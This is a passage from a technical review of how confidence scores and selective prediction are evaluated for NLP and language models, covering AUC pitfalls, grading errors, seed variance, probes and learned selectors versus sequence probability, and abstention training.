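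The two precision–recall areas are almost equal, although the first model's confidence score is better than random and the second's is worse. The risk–coverage AUC is even more misleading, because it is lower, and therefore better, for the second model. Both areas depend on the answers as well as the confidence, and the second model's nine right answers out of ten outweigh its bad ranking.

Xin and colleagues' measure, the share of misordered pairs among all pairs of examples, does not solve this. They divide by the square of the number of examples, so both models score 7/100. Gu and Hopkins divide instead by the number of pairs that could be misordered. With $c$ right answers among $n$, and $m$ pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence, their measure is

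$$\text{refinement} = 1 - \frac{m}{c\,(n-c)}$$

The weaker model scores 1 − 7/24, or 0.71, and the stronger one scores 1 − 7/9, or 0.22. A random order scores 0.5 on average, whatever the accuracy.

Refinement compares each correct answer with each incorrect one and measures how often the correct answer's confidence is at least as high. AUROC is the same except that it counts a tied pair as half. A system that gave every answer the same confidence would get a perfect refinement of 1 but an AUROC of 0.5, so AUROC is safer for evaluating a calibrator that gives many answers the same score.

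### Lower accuracy raises every AUC

The model is less accurate out of domain, so the AUC rises for every method even if the confidence score ranks answers as well as before. Varshney and colleagues report that MaxProb's AUC for their SQuAD model rose from 6.71 on familiar questions to 46.73 on unfamiliar ones. They don't report the model's accuracy, but a similar model tested by Kamath and colleagues got 19% of the SQuAD questions wrong and 61% of the unfamiliar ones. The table uses those error rates to estimate the range of possible AUCs.

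| SQuAD model, AUC in per cent | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible order | about 1.9 | about 26 |
| Random order | about 19 | about 61 |
| MaxProb | 6.71 | 46.73 |
| MaxProb on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (random) | about 0.28 | about 0.59 |
| Gain of the forest classifier, in points | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| The same gain as a share of the possible gain | about 12% | about 4% |

If MaxProb had scored the same on the 0-to-1 scale for unfamiliar questions as for familiar ones, its AUC on unfamiliar questions would still have been about 36. Lower accuracy therefore accounts for roughly 29 of the 40 points by which its AUC rose, and worse ranking for the other 11. The adjustment also reverses the comparison for the forest classifier, which gained more raw points on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. It closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect ranking on familiar questions,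 but only 4% on unfamiliar ones.

The 0-to-1 scale is the normalized AUC that Cattelan and Silva used for image classifiers. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses the same scale because a model that makes many errors has a high raw AUC even when its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

None of this affects which of two confidence scores does better on the same answers. For methods that change the answers, Gu and Hopkins recommend reporting refinement together with an area score, because a method could rank its answers better while making the answers themselves worse.

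### The weight of a confident mistake

An early mistake weighs more in the AUC because it stays in every later average. On a test of $n$ answers, a mistake in place $k$ adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

When 1,000 answers are ranked by confidence, a mistake in the most confident answer adds 0.75 points to an AUC in per cent, while a mistake in the 500th adds 0.07. With 400 answers, about the size of the MRPC test set, a mistake in the most confident answer adds 1.6 points.

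*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weighting is excessive and shows that it can make the worse of two systems look better. On CIFAR-10, a system trained with the Deep Gamblers loss was more accurate than a dropout system and ranked its answers better, yet the dropout system had the better AUC. A few very confident mistakes, out of 446 in total, caused this reversal, and they were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

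Their replacement counts, at each threshold, the wrong answers shown as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. Averaging this generalized risk over coverage gives the AUGRC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy. The first term is Xin and colleagues' share of misordered pairs, and the second depends only on accuracy. A mistake ranked first now has about twice the weight of one in the middle, compared with about eleven times under the ordinary AUC. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by each measure, the top three changed on five of six image datasets. They did not test any text datasets.

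The AUGRC still combines accuracy with ranking, by design, because a deployed system benefits from both. It is 0.15 and 0.075 for the two invented models above, so the model with the harmful confidence score again gets the better (lower) value. The AURC's heavy weight on early mistakes may suit an operator who plans to answer only the few questions the system is surest of. For everyone else, a comparison at the coverage they will use is easier to interpret than either area.

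All of these measures treat every mistake as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) instead assigns a separate cost to a wrong answer on each of 15,000 questions. If a wrong answer costs $L$, a needless refusal costs $C$ and a right answer earns 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is at least $(L - C)/(1 + L)$. With a refusal cost of 2, the paper's main setting, an error cost of 5 requires a 50% chance of being right and an error cost of 11 requires 75%. No single confidence threshold would then be right for both questions, even with perfectly calibrated confidence. The costs come from language models that compared the questions in groups of four, so the exact values are open to dispute. The main experiments score only whether a model answered or refused, so they don't show whether MaxProb or a learned score would do better under unequal costs.

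### Right answers marked wrong

The mistakes made with the highest confidence affect the AUC most and are also the most likely to be grading errors. Kamath and colleagues count an answer as right only if it matches an accepted answer exactly, apart from small differences such as capitalization. For two pairings of known and unknown domains, they read a random 100 of the 1,000 wrong answers in which their calibrator had the most confidence.

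With NewsQA as the known domain and TriviaQA as the unknown one, 62% of these "errors" were valid alternative answers or slightly longer or shorter versions of the accepted answer. With HotpotQA as the unknown domain, the share was 34%. At 80% accuracy, the calibrator gave roughly 900 wrong answers on a test of 8,000 questions, about the size of the pool from which these errors were sampled. If the percentages apply to those 900 answers, the true risk was about 8% with TriviaQA and 13% with HotpotQA, rather than the nominal 20%.

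Kamath and colleagues also examined correct answers that the calibrator had rejected. In the TriviaQA pairing, the passage lacked enough evidence for 25% of these answers. In the HotpotQA pairing, 65% were the only phrase in the passage that could plausibly answer the question, so the model may have guessed. Low confidence was reasonable in both cases, but the grading penalizes it. Kamath and colleagues did not examine MaxProb's errors in the same way, so we can't tell from this sample whether better grading would widen or narrow the gap between the two scores.

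Exact matching has the same weakness with language models that write their own answers. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 outputs from their experiments. Of the 62 that exact matching had marked as errors, 40 were right (21 on TriviaQA and 19 on NQ-Open), 19 were wrong and three were unclear. All 64 outputs that exact matching had accepted were right. Terven and colleagues chose the outputs to cover different labels and decisions, so 40 in 62 is not an estimate for the whole test. One person did the review, starting from labels that ChatGPT proposed and with the reference answers in view.

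### How grading can favour a calibrator

A grader that missed right answers at random would blur every comparison without reversing it. Suppose a share $f$ of the answers marked wrong are really right. Let $A$ be the chance that an accepted right answer has higher confidence than a truly wrong one, and $B$ the chance that it has higher confidence than a right answer the grader missed. The measured AUROC is then

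$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-f)\,A + f\,B$$

If the misses are unrelated to confidence, $B$ is 0.5 for every method. With $f = 0.4$, a true value of 0.85 is then measured as 0.71 and a true value of 0.78 as 0.67, so the better method still ranks higher. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for independent errors on large test sets. Systematic errors can change the order of the methods, and the paper shows that picking a favourable grader can put a chosen method in the top three more often.

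A calibrator trained on exact-match labels can raise $B$ without getting any better at spotting real mistakes. If long or unusually worded answers often fail to match the reference, it learns to give them low scores, and exact-match grading then rewards those low scores. If $A$ is 0.80 for both MaxProb and the calibrator, $B$ is 0.5 for MaxProb and 0.7 for the calibrator, and $f = 0.4$, the measured AUROCs are 0.68 and 0.76, even though the two are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Exact-match grading can also penalize a calibrator trained on careful human judgments, which would correctly give high scores to some answers that exact matching rejects.

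The question answering evidence suggests that grading has a real but modest effect on the measured difference. The random forest of Kamath and colleagues was trained on exact-match labels, and its inputs included answer length, the one most directly related to near-matches. Removing that input raised its AUC by only 0.13 points, so the forest gained little from it. Terven and colleagues also trained their learned selector on exact-match labels. When they corrected the grades of the outputs they had reviewed, its lead over a calibrated confidence threshold on their cost-based score fell from 0.0183 to 0.0180 on TriviaQA, and from 0.0188 to between 0.0148 and 0.0158 on NQ-Open, depending on how they settled the unclear cases. The lead shrank on both datasets, as it would if the selector had learned some of the grader's systematic errors. But they corrected only a small part of the outputs,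 and a full review could change the result more.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found a case where the conclusion reversed. They asked two language models for answers and for the probability that each answer was right, then compared this raw confidence with rescaled versions fitted to exact-match labels. They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the 0 or 1 label, where lower is better.

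Exact matching marked one right answer wrong. Its raw confidence was 1.00 and its rescaled confidence was 0.72, so the squared errors were 1 and 0.52. If the answer had been marked right, they would have been 0 and 0.08. Every right answer marked wrong shifts the comparison towards whichever confidence score is lower for that answer.

Exact matching marked 42% of the right answers in the test as wrong but accepted no wrong ones. On 141 answers, the rescaled scores looked 0.239 better than raw confidence under exact matching but were 0.103 worse under human labels (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). At a threshold of 0.8, the rescaled scores withheld about 57 more right answers per 100 than raw confidence did, but about 8 more wrong ones. On 144 answers to new questions, they were only 0.017 worse, and the interval included zero.

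This flip came more from how high the confidence scores were than from how they ranked the answers, because Feng and colleagues mostly compared rescaled versions of one score. It therefore matters most to an operator who fixes the threshold beforehand. On a test of 998 answers, language models that graded with the reference answers did much better than exact matching but still rejected many correct answers. A grader that also consulted retrieved facts did best. Terven and colleagues had earlier tried a language model as grader, but dropped it after it agreed with the expected judgment in only 44 of 56 test cases.

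Grading errors of this kind can't explain the results on natural language inference or duplicate detection, where the answer is one of two or three fixed labels. The small differences on these tasks are more likely to be due to chance.

### One trained model or ten

Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds make different mistakes, and a confidence score may rank one model's answers better than the other's. Gu and Hopkins used ten seeds per task and found "considerable variation from trial to trial" in every method.

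By their estimate, dropout beat MaxProb in about 73% of trials, so a researcher who trained one model for one task would find dropout worse about a quarter of the time. Two researchers each running one such trial would disagree on which method was better about 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), even if neither made a mistake.

Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of chance in the test questions with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set at random from the old one and compares both methods on each draw. The 95% interval is 1.01 to 1.69 AUC points, apparently for the calibrator's lead of 1.1 points over MaxProb on a model retrained with known out-of-domain data. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. The interval does not cover variation between training seeds, because they trained only one answering model on each training set. Their ten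 random splits changed only the calibrator's data. All 20 pairings of domains also share a single SQuAD model, so 20 wins out of 20 are less independent than they seem. Ye and Durrett's similar result with another model is better evidence on whether the result holds across models.

Terven and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds. The selector's lead over the confidence threshold on TriviaQA was 0.0189, 0.0196 and 0.0164, but these three runs shared one fixed answering model and one set of training answers, which removes much of the variation that a full repetition would include. When they retrained the answering model, the gain from one change to the training reward was 0.0510, 0.0747 and −0.0185, so a single run could have suggested that the change helped or that it hurt.

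Varshney and colleagues report no repeated runs, seeds or intervals. Of the 18 comparisons between their forest classifier and MaxProb, 12 differ by less than one AUC point. Xin and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much such numbers vary when someone else trains the model. With BERT-base and plain MaxProb, the two studies nearly agree on MNLI, but on MRPC Xin and colleagues' result converts to an AUC of about 8.3, against 6.13 for Varshney and colleagues. The test examples and training settings may differ, so this gap may not come from seed variance alone, but it is larger than any gain on familiar MRPC data in the 2022 tables.

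Much of that variation cancels when two scores rank the same model's answers, as the forest and MaxProb do. Label smoothing requires training a new model, so the variation does not cancel. Its differences of 0.05 to 0.3 points on four of the five familiar datasets are therefore uninformative.

The direction of the forest's results is more informative than their size. The forest classifier beat MaxProb for all six training sets on unfamiliar data, which would happen once in 64 times if the two were equally good and the six results independent. The results are not fully independent, because the inference models share test datasets, but a small real gain out of domain is still more likely than chance. On adversarial data, the forest lost for five of the six. A result at least that bad for the forest would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the evidence that calibrators do harm on adversarial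 questions is weaker.

The 2022 study's main conclusion is that the gains over MaxProb are small, so the missing repetitions do little to weaken it. They matter more for the study's finer rankings, such as which method is best for which task. For example, dropout's average changes on natural language inference are too small to show that it helps there.

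## For language models that write their own answers, does a learned selector carry over to new datasets?

Most of the models in the comparisons so far picked an answer from a set of candidates, such as labels or stretches of a passage. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its softmax gives probabilities for individual tokens rather than whole answers. Researchers have had to choose a replacement for MaxProb, and whether a learned score beats the model's own confidence depends partly on that choice.

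### Two replacements for MaxProb

Sequence probability is the closest equivalent. At each step, the model gives the next token a probability that depends on the question $x$ and the tokens already written. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer $y$. In logarithms,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A long answer gets a low probability even when every token is nearly certain. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. Many studies therefore divide the sum of the token log-probabilities by the number of tokens $T$, which gives both answers the same mean, −0.105. But one doubtful word among many certain ones can lower the mean only slightly. An answer with nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.2 has a higher mean log-probability (−0.17) than an answer with ten tokens at 0.8 (−0.22), even if the token at 0.2 is the name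 that decides whether the answer is right.

Neither version is quite MaxProb, because MaxProb divides probability among competing answers, while sequence probability divides it among competing wordings. Suppose a model would write "Paris" 40% of the time, "Paris, France" 30% and "It is Paris" 20%. Its top wording scores only 0.40, although it would answer Paris 90% of the time. On another question, it might write "Lyon" 45% of the time and "Marseille" 45%. Either answer would score 0.45, higher than "Paris", although the model is less certain. Models also often pick the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding), which may not produce the most likely answer overall.

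Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by sampling several answers per question, grouping those that mean the same and measuring how spread out the groups are. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.884 for semantic entropy and 0.664 for sequence likelihood with Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA. Across the four models compared, sequence likelihood ranged from 0.504, about chance, to 0.783 on the same dataset. Its strength as a baseline therefore depends on the model, and a learned score that beats it may have beaten a baseline that was close to chance.

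The other replacement, P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The developer shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. This avoids splitting the probability among different wordings of the same answer, but it requires running the model a second time. MaxProb is always the probability of the model's most probable answer, but P(True) is separate from the probabilities that produced the answer, so a model can write an answer and then give it a P(True) of 0.2.

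P(True) also depends on the prompt, which in some versions includes worked examples. *SeSE* (2025) found that a P(True) score with such examples got much worse when the test questions came from a different distribution than the examples. That paper proposes a competing score, but the result is plausible because worked examples act as a small training set.

### A selector trained on 8,000 trivia answers

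Terven and colleagues used P(True) as the baseline for their learned selector. Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, answered factual questions without any passage or search results. They built the selector in four steps.

1. The unmodified model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, one by greedy decoding and three by random sampling, which gave 8,000 candidates.
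2. Exact matching against the reference answers labelled each candidate right or wrong.
3. A copy of the model with a small set of trainable extra weights (a LoRA adapter) read each question and candidate and learned to predict the label.
4. A logistic curve, fitted on 500 other TriviaQA questions, turned the copy's output into a probability.

The selector and the baseline both start from the gap $z$ between the logits for "True" and "False", and both convert it in the same way:

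$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha z + \beta)}}$$

The baseline takes $z$ from the unmodified model, and the selector takes it from the trained copy. Each has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each system shows an answer only if $\hat{p}$ exceeds a required probability of being correct, which Terven and colleagues set at 65% and 85%. They kept $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unchanged when testing on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 NQ-Open questions. Both systems scored the same answers, so any difference in results comes from the confidence score.

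The selector ranked answers better than P(True) on both datasets. On TriviaQA, its AUROC averaged 0.852 over three training seeds, against 0.779 for P(True). The gain was larger on NQ-Open, the unfamiliar dataset, where the selector scored 0.787 and P(True) scored 0.648.

Extra labels alone do not explain the gain. In a control, Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels to fit a logistic curve to the unmodified model's $z$. The AUROC stayed at 0.779 because such a curve cannot change the order of the answers, and coverage and risk barely changed. The selector improved by learning something new from the text of the question and answer. Training all three seeds took 1.9 hours on one machine, plus 1.8 hours to prepare the candidates.

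| Test set | Required chance of being right | P(True): coverage | P(True): risk | Selector: coverage | Selector: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 65% | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 85% | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

Across the 65% and 85% settings combined, the selector had higher coverage on TriviaQA than the P(True) filter (30.9% versus 20.2%) and lower risk (14.5% versus 23.0%). Most of the extra coverage came from the 85% setting, where the filter showed only two answers because its calibrated probabilities almost never went that high. The 65% setting is more informative because both systems answered about the same share of questions. There, the selector gave about 50 fewer wrong answers on 2,000 questions.

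On NQ-Open, the selector averaged −0.012, better than the P(True) filter's −0.031 but worse than the 0 a system gets by never answering. Under the study's scoring rule, the average score per question is coverage times the difference between the accuracy of the shown answers and the required accuracy. The selector's answers were right 54% of the time when the rule required 65%, and 66% of the time when it required 85%. At the 85% setting, the filter scored slightly higher than the selector only because it gave a single answer, which was wrong but barely lowered its average.

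### Why the ranking carried over and the threshold did not

The ranking and the threshold depend on different things. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with a particular score is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

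The AUROC depends only on the first factor on the right-hand side, which describes how the scores of correct answers differ from those of incorrect ones. A probability threshold also depends on the second factor, which changes with the difficulty of the dataset.

When the unmodified model answered directly and could abstain, its answers were right about 57% of the time on TriviaQA and 26% on NQ-Open, so the odds of being right were about 3.8 times lower on NQ-Open. If the scores of right and wrong answers were distributed the same way on both datasets, a score that corresponds to an 85% chance of being right on TriviaQA would correspond to only 60% on NQ-Open, and 65% would become 33%. An operator who wanted 85% on NQ-Open would have to set the TriviaQA threshold at about 96%. Bakman and colleagues also found that thresholds missed their targets when moved between datasets.

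A corrected threshold would not have fixed everything, though. Terven and colleagues also tested six thresholds on a fixed panel of 200 questions from each dataset. On TriviaQA, raising the required chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90% cut the selector's risk from 16.1% to 1.6%. On NQ-Open, the same change cut coverage from 17.0% to 2.2%, but risk only fell from 39.2% to 38.5%. The answers the selector trusted most were therefore hardly more accurate than the others it accepted, and no threshold on that panel came close to 85% accuracy. The panel is small, and some of these errors are probably right answers that exact matching rejected, as the grading audit suggests. But the AUROC of 0.787 measures the whole ranking, so it doesn't show how accurate the top-ranked answers are, and those are the only ones a cautious operator uses.

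By this report's standard, the selector still beats P(True) out of domain. At a required chance of 75%, it answered 10.5% of the NQ-Open panel with a risk of 34.9%, while the P(True) filter answered 6.5% with a risk of 69.2%. However, Terven and colleagues did not test sequence probability, and P(True) is often the weaker of the two baselines.

### Probes and fine-tuned confidence before 2025

A probe takes less compute to run than a selector because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Early studies reached different conclusions about whether probes carry over to new data. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* trained a classifier to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, before it proposes one. A classifier trained only on TriviaQA was often poorly calibrated on other tasks, mostly because it was underconfident. More varied training data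 improved the calibration but made the classifier overconfident. On unfamiliar tasks, its AUROC generally rose with the size of the model.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) trained probes on some tasks, tested them on others, and found that they did not carry over. The paper suggests that the probes may have learned quirks of their training tasks, in which case more varied training data might help, or that there may be no signal of error that all tasks share. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on many datasets at once and reported evidence of a shared signal.

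*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear classifier on the model's activations to predict whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. The developer gets the training labels by sampling several answers to each question and computing their semantic entropy, so no labels of right and wrong are needed. A new question requires no extra samples. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports that such a probe, with Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, reached an AUROC of 0.723, above the 0.664 of sequence likelihood but far below the 0.884 of semantic entropy itself. On MedicalQA, likelihood did better than the probe (0.690 against 0.626), but the standard deviations there are about 0.055, so that lead is uncertain.

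Fine-tuned confidence methods change a language model's weights instead of adding a small classifier. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* takes this approach, as does the selector of Terven and colleagues.

### Testing probes on ten datasets

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes with both replacements for MaxProb on four open models and ten datasets. They found that the choice of token matters a great deal. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether it is right, so a score from that word is more useful than one from the last token or an average over the whole sentence. They identified these tokens using matching rules or a second language model. The table shows AUROCs for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

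| Score | Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, whole answer | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, deciding tokens only | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the last deciding token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe did best in all four columns, but computing the plain score from the right tokens closed much of the gap. With Mistral-7B before instruction tuning, the lowest probability among the deciding tokens scored 0.85 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.84 for the probe and 0.57 for P(True).

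Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the lowest-logit score. Most of what carried over was information already available from the logits without a probe.

Two choices in the test favored the probes. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset, which requires labels from it. They also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so they counted a probe that scored 0.30 on a new dataset as scoring 0.70. An operator without labels could not know that the probe's ranking was reversed. The weak transfer is therefore more convincing than the same result would be in a stricter test.

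Some transfer remained after the subtraction, mainly between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, which all test factual recall, and among three datasets that test common-sense reasoning. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues found that their random forest helped most when the known and unknown domains resembled each other. The transfer that Terven and colleagues tested, between TriviaQA and NQ-Open, was fairly easy because both datasets test factual recall.

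### When plain sequence probability wins

Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare learned scores with sequence probability on held-out datasets. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) trained learned scores on all its datasets except one and tested them on that one, using Llama 3.1 8B. The learned scores performed much worse than with in-domain training, and the probe SAPLMA did about as well as a random score. A hybrid of the paper's own learned score and sequence probability held up better, and did best on the multiple-choice test MMLU. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performed at near-random levels outside their training data, even between question answering tasks with a similar structure.

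Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic comparison in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes on 1,800 examples each and tested them under progressively larger shifts. They measured performance with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. The ratio equals 1 minus Cattelan and Silva's normalized AUC when each answer is scored as right or wrong, but Stacey and colleagues mostly used graded correctness scores from an automatic checker.

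The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three datasets with short answers (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA). Sequence probability needs no training, so its score is the same in every column.

| Score | Same dataset | All datasets but the test one | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
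| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, final layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| UHead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

UHead is a small transformer that takes attention patterns and token probabilities as input. HUQ-SATMD combines sequence probability with a score based on how far an answer's activations are from those of training examples. It was the only learned score in the study to beat sequence probability out of domain, and it did so by 0.02 in one column for one of the two models. With the other model, Gemma 2 9B, sequence probability scored 0.64. The middle-layer probe scored 0.58 on its own dataset and between 0.11 and 0.35 on others.

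These gaps are much larger than the noise. The table comes from a single random seed, but when Stacey and colleagues repeated the middle-layer probe with five seeds on fewer datasets, the out-of-domain standard deviation was 0.03 to 0.05. The five-seed averages were lower than the single-seed figures, at 0.31 instead of 0.36 for leave-one-out training and 0.22 instead of 0.30 for another task.

Some design choices affect performance much more on new datasets than on familiar ones. Scores from the middle and final layers differ by only 0.09 on the same dataset, but by up to 0.49 when the training data comes from another task. Averaging the activations over the answer's tokens also transferred better than using only the last token. The choice of layer may explain why SAPLMA looked random in the 2025 leave-one-out study and scored 0.46 here, because Stacey and colleagues list that study as using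 the final layer.

The activations do contain information about errors, since linear probes still did well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each dataset separately. The probes seem to fail on new datasets because the relationship between activations and correctness changes, so a boundary that separates right from wrong trivia answers is in the wrong place for another task.

This evidence has limits. Stacey and colleagues tested probes, and a fine-tuned selector like that of Terven and colleagues might carry over better, since its training used 8,000 examples and could adjust a whole language model. The models Stacey and colleagues tested were also small, and the 2022 P(IK) results suggest that learned confidence carries over better in larger ones. Each test set comes from one dataset, so the study measures ranking within a single domain, where Kamath and colleagues also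 found almost no gain from a calibrator. A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions might favour the learned scores more. The results also depend on how answers are graded. After training on several datasets from another task, the middle-layer probe kept 71% of its in-domain score when a language model graded the answers, compared with 56% under the automatic checker.

### Long answers

Sequence probability loses its advantage when the answers are long. On PubMedQA and two news summarization datasets, it scored −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma, no better than random. This is probably because a long text can be worded in many ways, so its probability depends more on phrasing than on facts. The middle-layer probe reached 0.32 with both models when trained on the same dataset, but only −0.05 to 0.12 when trained on any other. For long answers, a probe is therefore of some use to a developer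 who has labels from the right domain, but neither score is useful without them.

Grades for long answers are also much less certain. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets and measured how well each automatic grader matched these human preferences, where 1 is perfect agreement. The checker scored 0.84 on SciQ and TriviaQA but 0.32 on XSum's summaries. Grading errors could therefore explain some of the apparent failure to transfer.

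*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025), the paper that introduced UHead, reports the opposite result for long texts. It trained UHead and other learned scores on claims in biographies written by language models, then tested them on other subjects, such as cities, artworks and landmarks. All the learned scores carried over to some degree, and UHead did best on both the biographies and the new subjects. On biographies, UHead beat the best score that needs no training by 16 points of area under the precision–recall curve.

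The two results are compatible if the size of the shift matters. A text about a city is similar in form to a biography, with short factual claims in running prose, whereas a summary and a trivia answer have little in common. The UHead study also scored single claims, while Stacey and colleagues applied UHead to whole answers, where it scored 0.17 with Llama and 0.34 with Gemma in leave-one-out tests. They also found that favourable reports about transfer often rely on synthetic test data, and that 46% of the papers they surveyed omitted a strong baseline that needs no training.

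A trained model can also beat a good simple score by only a small margin. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train models to decide whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger model. With Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the trained model scored 0.80 on macro-F1, which weighs both decisions equally, against 0.76 for the lowest token probability in a single written answer. Unlike the token-probability score, the trained model doesn't need a full written solution before it decides. Yang and colleagues report that the skill transfers to other domains and datasets.

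### Falling back on probability

If a learned score helps on familiar questions and sequence probability is safer elsewhere, a system can switch between them. Stacey and colleagues tested such a rule, Hybrid Back-Off. It measures how far a question's activations lie from the training data and ranks that distance among those of the training examples, from 0 for the nearest to 1 for the farthest. With $R$ as the rank, the weight on sequence probability is

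$$w = \min(1,\; R + 0.5)$$

The middle-layer probe gets the remaining weight, $1 - w$. For a question with a rank of 0.2, sequence probability gets 70% of the weight and the probe gets 30%. For any question farther out than the median training example, sequence probability gets all the weight. By contrast, HUQ, the older hybrid method, uses sequence probability alone for familiar questions and adds the learned score for unfamiliar ones.

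On short answers, Hybrid Back-Off scored 0.66 with Llama and 0.67 with Gemma on familiar data, slightly above both of its components. On the three larger shifts, it scored exactly the same as sequence probability with both models because it had stopped using the probe. In leave-one-out tests, it gained 0.04 with Llama and lost 0.03 with Gemma. Hybrid Back-Off limits the harm from a bad probe but rarely improves on sequence probability out of domain.

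Stacey and colleagues designed the rule using SciQ, which is also one of the three short-answer test sets. The rule ranks each score across the whole test set before combining the scores, so a live system that receives one question at a time would need stored past questions to rank against.

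## Does training a model to say "I don't know" beat a threshold on its confidence?

A selector or a probe scores an answer after the model has written it, whereas abstention training teaches the model to decide whether to answer. At the same coverage, the best models trained this way make fewer mistakes than the original model with a threshold on its confidence. Most of that gain comes from better answers, though, and a developer can also get that part with a threshold by first training the model for accuracy.

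### Relabelled examples and rewards

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) teaches a model to abstain using ordinary training examples. The starting model first answers every training question once. Each training example then contains the question and the right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, the model answers a question and then states whether it is sure, and an operator can treat "unsure" as an abstention. A second version replaces the answer to every question the model missed with a phrase such as "It is not known", discarding the right answers to those questions.

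The labels describe what the model knew before training, but training changes what it knows. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to avoid this problem. For each training question, the current model writes several responses, and another language model grades them. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training makes the responses that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

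Suppose the model writes one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.25, so the abstention is better than average and becomes more likely. With two right answers, one wrong and one abstention, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. If $p$ is the chance of being right and $r$ the reward for abstaining, answering pays when

$$p - (1-p) > r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

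With $r = 0$, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. The usual reward scores an abstention the same as a mistake, so the model should always guess.

### One point against a curve

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Without access to documents, the trained model answered 38.7% of the test questions correctly and 16.3% wrongly, so its coverage was 55.0% and its risk 29.6%. The untrained model had a coverage of 84.6% and a risk of 52.6%. Wei and colleagues' score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from −4.4 to 22.4.

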